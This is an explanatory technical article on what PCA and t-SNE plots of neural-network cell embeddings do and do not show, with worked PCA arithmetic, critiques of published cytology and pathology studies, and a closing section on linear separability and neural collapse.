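# PCA plots of cell embeddings in diagnostic image models: what clusters show about what a network has learned

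## How an image of cells becomes a coloured scatter plot

A PCA plot of cell embeddings is a scatter plot in which each point represents one microscope image of a cell, positioned using the numbers a neural network computes for that image. Researchers who train networks to recognise cell types or blood diseases often publish such a plot next to their accuracy figures. They colour each point by the cell's true type, and if the colours form separate clusters, they tend to conclude that the network has learned something real about cells.

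The list of numbers for one image is its embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method from the early twentieth century, reduces that space to two dimensions. Such plots are older than modern neural networks. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reprints one from 1960 that shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. Unlike shell measurements, a diagnostic network's embeddings are a product of training, often on the same labels that later supply the colours, and this causes much of the difficulty in reading the plots.

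### From the image to a predicted class

Sulley and Tranesh (2026), in *An interpretable deep learning framework for multiclass bone marrow cytomorphology classification*, used 171,373 images of single cells. Experts had labelled each image with one of 21 cell types, or classes, such as lymphocyte (a kind of white blood cell). The main network was EfficientNet-B3, an image model already trained on everyday photographs, which they trained further on the cell images.

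Each image enters as 300 by 300 pixels in three colour channels, or 270,000 numbers. The encoder, a stack of layers that turns an image into a list of numbers, reduces these to 1,536. This process is easier to picture in a smaller network that Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) built for white blood cells in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*. Its input is a grid of 78 by 78 pixels in two channels. As the grid passes through the layers, its height and width shrink while the number of channels grows to a maximum of 256. The network then outputs two probabilities, one for each cell type.

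The 1,536 numbers in the marrow network are its penultimate features: what a classifier computes for an image just before its final, linear decision layer. Call the list $h$. The final layer computes 21 scores,

$$s = Wh + b,$$

where each row of $W$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ adds a constant for each class. A standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the largest probability is the prediction. On validation images that Sulley and Tranesh had kept out of training, the prediction matched the experts' label 87.6% of the time.

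Researchers plot these features rather than those of an earlier layer because everything the network uses to tell cell types apart has to pass through them, so two images with the same $h$ get the same prediction. Sulley and Tranesh collected $h$ for many images, projected the lists to two dimensions separately with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and coloured the points by the experts' labels.

### PCA on four cells

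PCA looks for the directions in which the points vary most. Suppose an encoder gave three features per cell and there were only four cells:

| Cell | Features | After centring | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7, 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| B | 8, 9, 1 | 2, 4, −1 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| C | 4, 1, 1 | −2, −4, −1 | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | −4, −2, 1 | −4.24 | −1.41 |

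The first step is to centre the features, which means subtracting each feature's mean (here 6, 5 and 2). The second is to form the covariance matrix. Each entry multiplies two centred features cell by cell and averages the products, so the entry for the first feature with itself is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The full matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 0 \\ 8 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

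The 8 means that the first two features rise and fall together. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that the direction of greatest variance must satisfy this equation, and that the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the points along that direction. Here the eigenvectors are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 18, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 2, and $(0, 0, 1)$ with variance 1. The last step is to keep the two eigenvectors with the largest variances and calculate each cell's position along them. For cell A the first coordinate is $(4 + 2)/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$.

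Explained variance is the share of the total variation that the plotted components keep, here (18 + 2)/(18 + 2 + 1), or about 95%. Software may print different eigenvalues for the same data because the usual practice, as Shlens (2014) notes in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, is to divide by $n-1$ rather than $n$. That would give 24, 2.67 and 1.33 here, with the same percentages. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so mirror-image plots are equivalent. Rescaling individual features, however, changes the components themselves. Embedding features have no natural units, so whether to standardise them first is a judgement call.

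The share of variation that two components keep differs widely between datasets. Jolliffe and Cadima get 95.5% from nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. In examples from de Bodt and colleagues, two components keep 49.1% for gene activity in mouse brain cells and only 5.8% for human genotypes. De Bodt and colleagues recommend printing the percentage on each axis. Sulley and Tranesh don't report this figure, so a reader cannot tell whether their PCA plot keeps most of the variation in the 1,536 features or very little of it.

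t-SNE and UMAP work from neighbours. They find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then move points around on the page until neighbours sit close together and the rest lie apart. The distance between two separate clumps therefore means little, and the axes mean nothing.

### Where the labels come in

None of the four steps used labels. Suppose A and B are lymphocytes and C and D are monocytes (another type of white blood cell). The first component then separates the two classes perfectly. Now suppose A and D are the lymphocytes instead. No point moves, but each colour now occupies two opposite corners of a rectangle, and no straight line divides them. The third feature separates these classes without error (it is 3 for one class and 1 for the other), but PCA dropped it because it held under 5% of the variance. Classes that a linear boundary separates in the full space can therefore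 mix in a PCA plot, so overlap in the plot is weak evidence of overlap in the features. Umar, Asif and Mahmood (2024), in *Lower-dimensional projections of cellular expression improves cell type classification*, give this mixing as their reason for supplementing PCA with a projection that uses labels.

PCA does not use the labels, but training a supervised network does, so clear separation is less impressive than it looks. Training penalises the network whenever it gives the experts' label a low probability, and adjusts every weight, including the encoder's, to reduce the penalty. Only a linear step comes after $h$, so the encoder has to arrange $h$ in a way that suits a linear boundary. Alain and Bengio (2016) likewise argue in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the training loss directly pushes the last layer's features towards classes that a linear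 boundary can divide, while earlier layers become separable only as a side effect. Late in training, the features can shrink towards a single point per label, which is called neural collapse.

Self-supervised encoders avoid this because they train on tasks that need no labels. Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *DinoBloom*, assembled over 380,000 blood-cell images from 13 datasets and trained one network to match the output of another on partly masked versions of the same image. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning Analysis of Peripheral Blood Smear for Prediction of Acute Inflammatory States*, trained an encoder on about 10 million cell images by having a second network rebuild each image from its embedding. If cell types form separate groups in such embeddings, the separation comes from the images rather than from cell-type labels, though it may reflect differences in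 stain or scanner (a batch effect) as well as in the cells.

Researchers can also measure separation directly, without a plot. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher fits to the embeddings of a frozen encoder to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. In ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs, the probe's error fell from 99% on raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. The label can differ from the one the network trained on, so a probe for the hospital is as easy to fit as a probe for the cell type. Probe scores need a baseline, since even the layers of a network with random, untrained weights cut the probe's test error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

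Koch and colleagues ran probes on the same marrow collection that Sulley and Tranesh used. Features from their smallest self-supervised encoder gave 85.9% accuracy, close to the 87.6% of the fully supervised network and well above the 65.2% from a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs. The two teams split the images differently, so the comparison with the supervised network is not precise, but the gap of under two points suggests that most of the separation between these classes is present in the images and does not depend on supervised training of the encoder. Accuracy is lower on the rare classes, so the 85.9% drops to 71.4% when every class counts equally.

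A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, whatever their labels. *Unveiling endothelial cell border heterogeneity* ran a clustering algorithm on a UMAP plot of cell-border images, then examined five random images from each of the larger clusters to find the border shape they shared. In a coloured plot of a supervised classifier, the classes are defined beforehand, and the clusters need not match them. One class may form two clusters, for example because two laboratories stained the slides, and neighbouring stages of maturation may share a single cluster.

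### Choices that change what a plot can mean

Papers do not always state which images they plotted. A network can fit its training images far better than new ones, so a plot of training images mostly reflects how well training went. Ng-Kee-Kwong, Philps and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised and unsupervised deep learning-based approaches for studying DNA replication spatiotemporal dynamics*, plotted all 858 of the cell nuclei they had labelled by hand, 60% of which had been used for training. *A Deep Learning Model for IMMP-Based Residual Disease Monitoring in AML*, a study of leukaemia cells, has separate t-SNE plots for the training, validation and independent test cohorts, which is more informative. Koch and colleagues fitted a UMAP to more than 80,000 cells from the training set and then placed cells from test patients on the finished map.

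Sulley and Tranesh do not state which images their plots contain. They describe splitting the images at random, not by patient, so even the validation images are held out only in a loose sense. The collection averages roughly 180 images for each of its 945 patients, so most patients probably contributed cells to both sides of the split.

What the colours represent matters as much to how the plot is read. Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues coloured each nucleus by the class their network predicted, not the class a person had assigned. A prediction is a simple function of the plotted features, so predicted colours tend to form tidy regions even where the network is wrong. Their network was wrong about 19% of the time on test images. Webb and colleagues coloured cells by true class and used a darker shade for misclassified ones, so their plot shows both the true class and the network's errors. Jang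 and colleagues printed one UMAP of 40,000 cells twice, coloured first by dataset and then by cell type.

Each point may represent a cell or a patient. *CytoSAE* (2025) describes a "barcode" for each leukaemia patient, which averages how often each learned visual feature appears across that patient's cells. Jang and colleagues pool at least 100 cells into one representation per blood smear. Plots of such averages can separate sick from healthy people even if no individual cell looks unusual, because illness changes the mix of cell types. When Jang and colleagues gave their model only each cell's type, not its appearance, it still detected septic shock with an AUROC of about 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

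### One inference, four claims

When classes separate in a plot, researchers usually infer that the model has learned meaningful categories. *Autoencoder-Assisted Stacked Ensemble Learning for Lymphoma Subtype Classification* reports that three lymphoma subtypes overlap in the PCA plot but separate better under t-SNE, and describes the second plot as "confirming that the model correctly detects substantial differences between lymphoma subtypes." This kind of inference combines at least four claims, which need different evidence.

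1. The features separate the labels. This concerns the full list of features and the images at hand, and a linear probe or the classifier's own accuracy tests it more exactly than a plot can. For a supervised network on its own training images it is close to guaranteed, provided that training worked.

2. The separation holds for new patients. Here the plotted cells have to come from people whose cells played no part in training, and preferably from other hospitals. The two datasets that overlap in the UMAP of Jang and colleagues share no patients, which is good evidence as far as it goes, but both come from one hospital and one model of imaging machine.

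3. The separation rests on biology. It could hold for every new patient at a hospital and still depend on how that hospital prepares its slides. Webb and colleagues worried about this and deleted the background of every image, so that traces of the experimental set-up could not give away the cell type. Accuracy was 95%, against 97–98% with looser filtering. Some of the missing points may have been leaked information and some may have been real cell detail that the strict filter removed; the figures cannot tell these apart. Nor can a plot coloured only by cell type, since it would look much the same either way.

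4. The plot shows how the model decides. The marrow classifier weighs 1,536 features and never computes the two coordinates on the page, so a gap between two clumps need not be where its decision boundary runs. *Towards Label-Free Single-Cell Phenotyping Using Multi-Task Learning* (2026) includes a claim of this kind, that a blood-cell model learns "biologically meaningful decision boundaries", though the evidence there is a table of errors: 87% of the mistakes confuse monocytes with lymphocytes, which can look alike. Errors at least come from the model's actual decisions. But a model that relied on some incidental cue would make the same mistakes if the cue happened to be similar in those two types, and to rule that out a researcher has to alter the cue and check whether the prediction changes.

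## What published cell studies concluded from such plots

Many later studies imitated a figure that shows skin lesions rather than single cells. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) trained a network on about 127,000 images of skin disease. For 932 test photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, they projected the 2,048 values in the network's last hidden layer with t-SNE and coloured the points by four disease groups. Melanomas clustered in the centre, ordinary moles on the right, and benign seborrheic keratoses opposite the carcinomas. The caption describes the plot as "showing how the algorithm clusters the diseases".

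The plot is well made for its kind. No lesion appears in both the training and test sets, so the plot supports the claim that the separation carries over to new lesions. It also shows slightly more than the training labels specified. The network was trained on 757 narrow disease classes, and its loss did not favour keeping the various kinds of melanoma together, so their grouping probably reflects how similar they look. But the colours mark only the disease, so a reader can't tell whether differences between cameras or clinics account for part of the grouping.

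Others soon repeated the analysis. *A Deep Learning Based Framework for Diagnosing Multiple Skin Diseases* (2021) has a t-SNE plot with a nearly identical caption, which mentions "four disease classes" in one sentence and eight in the next. The paper concludes that its method can separate skin diseases "objectively". A reader could already learn this, more precisely, from the classifier's test accuracy.

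A plot is more useful if it shows something the labels don't contain, such as an order among the classes or a distinct group inside one of them. Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2017) found both in *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning*. They worked with 32,266 Jurkat cells, human T lymphocytes that multiply indefinitely in culture. Each cell was labeled with one of seven stages of the cell cycle, the sequence in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. The network assigned these stages from unstained light images with 79.4% accuracy. In a t-SNE plot of its last layer, the validation cells formed a long cylinder with the stages in chronological order, although the labels did not specify an order.

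Eulenberg and colleagues then recoloured the cells by DNA content, which they had measured with a fluorescent dye. DNA content increases as a cell copies its genome, and it also increased along the cylinder. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the stage labels relied partly on the same dye. The gradual rise within a stage is new information, but the article includes only a colour map to show it and no correlation coefficient. The researchers also warn that a trace of fluorescence may leak into the unstained channels, in which case the network could have learned DNA content from the dye and not from the cell's shape.

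The other discovery is harder to explain away. A small group of points sat apart from the rest and contained cells from all three of the stages between divisions, so the stage labels could not have created it. Randomly chosen cells from this group had broken walls and outgrowths, whereas cells from the main body were round with clear borders. Eulenberg and colleagues concluded that these were dead cells that had slipped through an earlier filter for debris. This is probably the best single result in favour of such plots. Anyone can check it by looking at the images, it is useful in practice, and no accuracy figure would have led to it. (It shows that the features retain information about damage. Whether damage affects the network's choice of stage is a separate matter.)

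### Five stages of DNA replication

Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues give the fullest example with PCA. They studied S phase, the part of the cell cycle when a cell copies its DNA, in mouse embryonic stem cells. A chemical label lights up where copying is under way, and the pattern changes from a diffuse glow to separate spots as S phase proceeds. The team sorted 858 nuclei by hand into early (384), early-mid (210), mid (110), mid-late (100) and late (54) stages. They then trained a ResNet-50, which chose the exact stage for 80.8% of the test nuclei (±5.9 percentage points).

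Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues applied PCA to the features of the last hidden layer and found that the nuclei formed a gradient from early to late S phase. t-SNE and UMAP gave consistent results. The researchers stress that the network was not given the order of the classes, and conclude that it "had learned to organise images of S-phase nuclei in a sequence" that follows S phase.

The network was trained on about 80% of the plotted nuclei, because the team added the validation images to the original 60% after tuning their settings. The colours show the stages the network predicted. A plot of the roughly 172 test nuclei, coloured by the stage a person assigned, would have been better evidence that new nuclei fall into the same order, though the test accuracy suggests that most of them would.

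The order is unlikely to be luck, since five classes can line up in 60 different ways if direction doesn't matter, and only one of these is correct. The more serious objection is that neighbouring stages look alike. Because the final layer is linear, the network can generally split its probability between early and mid only when a nucleus has features somewhere between those of the two classes. If many nuclei link early to mid and mid to late, but almost none link early directly to late, the classes form a chain. PCA will then tend to lay the chain along its first component, often bending it into an arch. If this explanation is right, the plot adds little to a table of the classifier's errors, since the order can be worked out from which stages it confuses.

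The labelling rules strengthen this objection. Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues called a nucleus "early-mid" if it had features of both early and mid S phase, and they defined "mid-late" in much the same way. Two of the five classes are therefore defined as blends of their neighbours. The labels contained information about which stages are adjacent, even though the network never received a ranking.

The order reflects a real resemblance between nuclei at adjacent stages, so it isn't an artefact. Eulenberg and colleagues say that their method depends on this resemblance. They found the same thing in 8,000 photographs of the retina, where four grades of diabetic eye disease appeared in order of severity. The points were sparser between "healthy" and "mild", which they attribute to those two grades overlapping less than the diseased grades do. But the objection does undermine the idea that the network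 has learned about time. The network has learned an order of appearance, which matches the order in time only if the process steadily changes how a cell looks.

In the study by Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues, the network labelled many more cells "early" when they lacked RIF1, a protein that controls when each part of the genome is copied. These cells accumulate patterns that people also mistake for early S phase. A plot coloured by the network's predictions would show them as cells at the start of S phase, although their replication is abnormal.

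Elapsed time can provide an independent check. The team used a drug to hold cells at the boundary of S phase, released them, and imaged them three hours later. The predicted shares of early-mid and mid nuclei rose as expected. This ties the predicted stages to elapsed time, though it doesn't test the plot itself. Researchers can also compare changes in stored red blood cells with time in storage, because every sample has a storage date. *Unstained Blood Smear Analysis*, a 2025 review, describes work by Doan and colleagues, who imaged cells from ten blood-bank units at 11 to 13 points over 42 days. They trained a network on six shape classes, using about 1% of the images. Embeddings of the rest showed a continuous drift from disc to sphere, with differences between donors that the six classes would have hidden.

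### The same nuclei without labels

Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues trained a second network without labels, so confusion between labels could not explain any order in its embeddings. They used BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a self-supervised method that rewards a network for giving matching embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. They trained the network on 16,197 nuclei and then embedded 45,128. PCA again showed a gradient from early to late, though it is clearest after zooming in on one crowded region, and the plot's axis limits exclude 177 outliers.

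The colours in this plot are the first network's predictions, so the plot shows agreement between two networks, one trained with stage labels and one without. This is decent evidence that the order is present in the images, but the order might reflect something simpler than stage. The team altered the training images only by flipping them, because they feared that stronger changes, such as changes of colour, could destroy the signs of stage. Training therefore did nothing to discourage the embeddings from tracking overall brightness, which may well change during S phase. In a related experiment on human cells, the first component accounted for 98.2% of the variance, as one would expect if a single crude quantity dominated the embeddings. The paper doesn't identify such a quantity.

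The self-supervised embeddings were more informative about mutant cells than the first network's stage counts. The team used a drug to switch off copies of the *Rif1* gene engineered to respond to it. Depending on the cell line, this left cells with one normal copy, a copy whose protein cannot bind its usual partner, or no working copy. The stage counts reflected the two severe changes but showed no increase in "early" nuclei when one normal copy remained. All three altered lines shifted along the second component of the BYOL embeddings, while the normal control did not (p = 0.15). Only cells with no RIF1 shifted far along the first component, which fits earlier evidence that only complete loss increases the number of replication sites.

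No label distinguished these genotypes during training, so the embeddings do show more than the class counts, but there are reasons for caution. The control also moved somewhat along the first component, so the drug treatment itself affects the embeddings; the authors suspect DNA damage from the enzyme that the drug activates. Their significance tests treat each nucleus as independent, even though thousands of nuclei came from just two clones per genotype. They also say it is speculative to interpret one component as the number of replication sites and the other as their arrangement.

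The experiment on human cells has a similar design. Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues trained BYOL on 2,443 nuclei from untreated bone-cancer cells, then switched on cyclin E1, a protein that makes DNA replication start at too many sites. Across 26,137 nuclei, the embeddings shifted progressively up to 48 hours, then partly back by 96 hours. Embeddings from separate networks for two replication markers followed the same general course. The team acknowledges that it cannot say what either component means here. A researcher could still use such a plot to detect a change, then examine the cells to find out what it was.

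### Groups that nobody labelled

Berryman, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Image-based phenotyping of disaggregated cells using deep learning*, photographed eight cancer cell lines after separating the cells from one another, which makes them all roughly spherical and hard to tell apart by eye. Their network reached a macro-F1 score (the average F1 across classes, weighted equally) of 95.3% on cells from a separate preparation. A t-SNE plot of 128 features from the network's penultimate layer for those test cells, coloured by true cell line, shows eight well-separated clusters, which Berryman and colleagues took as a sign of feature quality. The plot is stronger evidence than a plot of training images would be because the cells came from a new preparation, but the macro-F1 score already gives most of that information. Leaving a whole class out of training is a more demanding test of whether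 features describe cells in general.

They then trained eight further networks, each on seven lines, and plotted the missing line with the others. It formed its own cluster each time, generally near lines from related tissue. For example, the leukaemia line HL60 was near two other leukaemia lines, and the breast line MCF7 was near the prostate line LNCaP. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, but the predicted probabilities also showed that the networks tended to assign an unfamiliar line to related lines. Berryman and colleagues concluded that the learned features could represent new cell types "in biologically relevant ways".

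There were exceptions, such as LNCaP, which the networks partly classified as Jurkat, a leukaemia line. The authors suggest that LNCaP's small training set may be responsible, but the networks in this test had not trained on LNCaP at all, so its size should hardly matter. Another possible cause is the culture medium, since LNCaP was grown in the same one as the three leukaemia lines, while the other four solid-tumour lines were grown in a different one. The leukaemia lines also grow in suspension, so they needed no enzyme to detach them from a surface. Related lines were therefore handled in similar ways, which may explain some of their apparent resemblance. It can't explain all of it, since MCF7 resembled LNCaP despite the different media.

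Tissue images give comparable results. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* (2018) used t-SNE to map 350 to 600 training tiles from each of 13 tissue classes, then added tiles from two tumour types that the network had not been trained on. Most of the added tiles fell in the empty space between the known classes. This could warn a pathologist that a sample belongs to none of the trained categories, whereas the softmax probabilities must sum to 1 over those categories whatever the image contains.

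In several plots, images that share a label form separate groups. *Real-time intraoperative diagnosis by deep neural network driven multiphoton virtual histology* (2019) trained a network only to tell cancer from normal tissue, yet collagen fibres, elastin fibres and small vesicles formed separate groups in a t-SNE plot of the network's 512 penultimate features. These structures are green, yellow and blue in the images, so an untrained network might have grouped them too. *Unsupervised discovery of dynamic cell phenotypic states from transmitted light movies* (2021) ran a clustering algorithm on the embeddings instead of judging groups by eye. Two of the eight clusters contained the same two cell types but differed in appearance, with darker and apparently flatter cells in one of them. The authors infer that single cell types have distinct sub-states. However, a clustering algorithm will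 also divide a continuum, and the visual differences alone don't rule that out. Experiments on hidden subclasses are a better test because the researcher knows the true groups.

Pattarone, Acion and colleagues (2021), in *Learning deep features for dead and living breast cancer cell classification*, cut microscope images into small patches, labelled each patch live or dead from a fluorescent stain, and kept all patches from the same original image on one side of the train-test split. They plotted 2,048 features of the test patches twice, coloured once by true label and once by predicted label. The points on the border between clusters were patches that contained both live and dead cells. The labels have no category for such a mixture, so the plot helps to explain the network's errors.

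### A diagnosis that belongs to the patient

In clinical work the label often describes a patient rather than a cell. Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, studied 106 patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital. This leukaemia needs urgent treatment, but genetic tests for the exchange between two chromosomes that defines it can take days. Their network scored each blood cell and averaged the scores to classify the patient. For the plot, they collected the outputs of the last four layers from 100 trained copies of the network, 6,800 numbers per cell, and applied PCA followed by UMAP. The plotted cells came from 24 later patients who were not used in training, half of whom had the disease.

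Sidhom and colleagues coloured the map by diagnosis, by predicted probability and by cell type, which is more informative than a single colouring. Some regions belonged mainly to one diagnosis. Among immature cells, the map showed promyelocytes (a precursor of some white blood cells) in patients with the disease and more monocyte-like cells in the others. They took this to suggest that the model "had learned the relevant and known biology".

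The colouring by cell type is good evidence that the features encode something about cells beyond the diagnoses used as training labels. The conclusion about the disease is less secure. Patients with this leukaemia have more promyelocytes, so the density of points would differ between the diagnoses even if the features encoded only cell type. Showing that the network recognises promyelocytes as diseased would require comparing promyelocytes from the two groups of patients.

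The training data also had a batch effect. Every patient from before 2018 had the disease, and the stain on a slide changes colour slightly as it ages, so a network could have learned to diagnose from the age of the stain. Sidhom and colleagues added blurred copies of the images as a third class, hoping to push the network towards cell structure. This probably helps less than they hoped, because the network has to detect whether an image is sharp but can still use colour to separate the two diagnoses among sharp images. The choice of patients for the plot is a better safeguard. All 24 arrived in 2019 or later and included both diagnoses, so the link between date and disease in the training data cannot easily explain the separation among them.

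Other results from the study are ambiguous. For a version of the network that classified cells individually, AUROC fell from 0.89 on the earlier patients to 0.74 on the later ones, which could mean that a shortcut stopped working or that there were too few patients. Platelets also carried a signal for the disease. The authors connect this with the bleeding and clotting problems the disease causes, but a difference in staining would also produce a signal across unrelated cell types.

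### Plots that mainly repeat the accuracy

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based predictive classification of functional subpopulations of hematopoietic stem cells*, drew a stronger conclusion than the other studies, although their plot was among the weakest. They trained a network to distinguish three populations of mouse blood-forming cells: long-term stem cells, short-term stem cells and multipotent progenitors, the more specialised cells that stem cells give rise to. The three populations were mixed together in PCA of the original images, but formed clusters with "limited overlap" after the network had processed the images. They wrote that this "proved" that the model can extract features specific to each cell type.

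A before-and-after comparison like this will almost certainly show clearer separation after training, because training on the labels rearranges the features to separate the classes. A fairer baseline would be the same network's features before training on these cells. Wang and colleagues also don't say which layer or images they plotted, and the clusters are hard to reconcile with their test results. The network's predictions matched the laboratory sorting for 60% of the long-term stem cells and 77% of each of the other two populations, or about 74% of test cells overall. If new cells formed three groups with little overlap, a linear classifier should do considerably better. The plot may include training cells, its colours may show predictions rather than laboratory labels, or the groups may overlap more than the description implies.

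Wang and colleagues rely on other experiments to argue that the network learned real biology. It performed about as well on long-term stem cells that the team had isolated with a different set of surface markers. It also classified as long-term 74% of 1,227 cells selected using an internal protein that mainly marks long-term stem cells. The same procedure worked much less well on three subtypes of multipotent progenitor. If the network could succeed just by recognising which dish or sorting run a cell came from, it would probably have succeeded there too. It is still unknown what the network relies on. Wang and colleagues doubt that size matters, but the progenitors averaged 8.44 micrometres across and both kinds of stem cell averaged 8.05, a difference more than ten times its standard error based on their figures.

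PCA and t-SNE plots of the same features can disagree, as they did in *Autoencoder-Assisted Stacked Ensemble Learning for Lymphoma Subtype Classification*, where the researchers trusted the clearer t-SNE plot. They used 15,000 tissue images, 5,000 for each subtype, and an encoder that learned without labels by compressing and reconstructing images. They also trained classifiers on 50 principal components, and the best single classifier reached 97.7% accuracy. The information needed to tell the subtypes apart was therefore in the linear components, though not in the first two, and the t-SNE plot adds little to the accuracy result.

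Any problem with the figure also affects it. The authors don't describe splitting the images by patient. If several images come from one slide, they will be close neighbours in the embedding, and t-SNE keeps close neighbours together. Every slide has a single diagnosis, so clusters of images from the same slide would look a lot like separation by disease. It is also unclear which images the authors scored, because they report 2,377 correct predictions but describe a test set of 10%, or 1,500 images.

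The main plots compare as follows.

| Study | Projection | Points plotted | Colours | Claims the plot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues | t-SNE | Test photographs | True disease group | Features separate the labels, including for new lesions |
| Eulenberg and colleagues | t-SNE | Validation cells | True stage; DNA content | The same for new cells; partly biological |
| Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues, supervised | PCA | All labelled nuclei, mostly training | Predicted stage | Features separate the predicted stages |
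| Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues, BYOL | PCA | Training and new nuclei | Stage predicted by the other network | Partly biological |
| Berryman and colleagues | t-SNE | New preparation; unseen lines | True cell line | Separation holds in a new preparation; partly biological |
| Sidhom and colleagues | PCA, then UMAP | Cells of 24 new patients | Diagnosis, prediction, cell type | Separation holds for new patients at one hospital; partly biological |
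| Wang and colleagues | PCA | Not specified | Cell type | At most, features separate the labels |
| *Autoencoder-Assisted Stacked Ensemble Learning for Lymphoma Subtype Classification* | PCA and t-SNE | Not specified | Lymphoma subtype | At most, features separate the labels |

None of these plots shows how a model reaches its decisions. The paired plots by Pattarone and colleagues come closest because they show where predictions differ from true labels, but the visible border comes from t-SNE and is not the classifier's decision boundary.

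Abdel Ghader, Babe and colleagues (2026) report overlap more openly in *ALIGNUS*, a study outside cell biology. They classified ultrasound images of the tongue to detect ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They split their data by patient and applied PCA only to held-out images. The two groups overlapped when each point was one image, and separated more clearly when each point was the average for one patient. They infer that averaging makes the representation more stable. But averaging about nine images per patient would reduce random variation in almost any features, and their test table lists only 14 patients, few enough for a gap to appear fairly easily. Their training loss also explicitly pulls images with the same diagnosis together, so the overlap between individual held-out images may be more informative than the separation between patient averages.

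## What PCA must show, and can hide, in a trained classifier

Some of the separation in these plots follows from how a classifier works, whatever its images contain. The final layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. It therefore prefers $k$ to another class $j$ exactly when

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot h + (b_k - b_j) > 0.$$

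The points that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If the network classifies every training image correctly, such a boundary separates each pair of classes with no training image on the wrong side, and the classes are called "linearly separable". So a researcher who shows that the penultimate features of the training images are linearly separable has restated the training accuracy. This is true whether or not the labels are correct, so a network that had memorised wrong diagnoses would have features that separate the images by those wrong diagnoses.

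Having many features makes separation even easier. In $d$ dimensions, flat boundaries can reproduce any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, barring coincidental alignments. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, and Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues labelled 858 nuclei. A linear classifier could probably reproduce those labels from the features of an untrained network, and it could reproduce random labels just as well. A linear probe is therefore informative only on images that were not used to fit it.

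Classes are harder to separate in a PCA plot than in the full embedding space, because they have to separate in the two directions that PCA selects. Separation that does appear is real, at least for the plotted points. PCA only discards coordinates, so a line that divides two classes in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary that divides the same points in the full space. But PCA can easily hide a gap that exists in the full space, depending on how much of the variance lies between the classes and how much lies within them.

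### Splitting the variance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of all the features and $\mu_c$ the mean for class $c$. Each cell's deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

$$h - \mu = (h - \mu_c) + (\mu_c - \mu).$$

The covariance matrix averages the products of these deviations. The cross terms cancel, because deviations from a class mean average to zero within that class, and this leaves

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B.$$

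Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, the spread of cells around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance, the spread of the class means around the overall mean.

The four cells A to D from the earlier PCA example have a total variance of 21. If A and B are lymphocytes and C and D are monocytes, the centred class means are (3, 3, 0) and (−3, −3, 0), and the between-class variance is 18, or 86% of the total. If A and D are the lymphocytes instead, the means are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the between-class variance is 1, or under 5%. PCA uses only the sum $\Sigma_T$, which is the same in both cases.

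Discriminant analysis, unlike PCA, uses the labels. It finds directions in which the between-class variance is large relative to the within-class variance, so for the second labelling it would choose the third feature, which PCA dropped. Umar and colleagues combined the two methods to classify cells by gene activity. On a set of 3,500 blood cells of nine types, the discriminant directions alone gave 80% accuracy, and adding 100 principal components raised it to 94%. The principal components evidently held information about cell type that the discriminant directions lacked. If a plot of discriminant directions shows the same cells that the analysis was fitted to, the classes separate partly because the directions were chosen to separate those cells.

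### Neural collapse

Supervised training shifts the balance towards $\Sigma_B$. The usual training loss never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps adjusting the features after the network has classified every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three families of network on seven standard image datasets well past that point. They found four linked changes, which they named neural collapse:

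- The within-class spread shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up at nearly the same point.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $K$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(K-1)$, which is as far apart as $K$ directions can all be at once.
- Each row of $W$ lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

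The second change makes all the class means equidistant. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, those of four form a regular tetrahedron, and those of more classes form a regular simplex, the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. Real networks approach this state to varying degrees. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that full collapse takes prolonged training, although the trend appears sooner, and *CÆNL* (2026) describes theoretical cases in which a network collapses but still performs poorly on new images.

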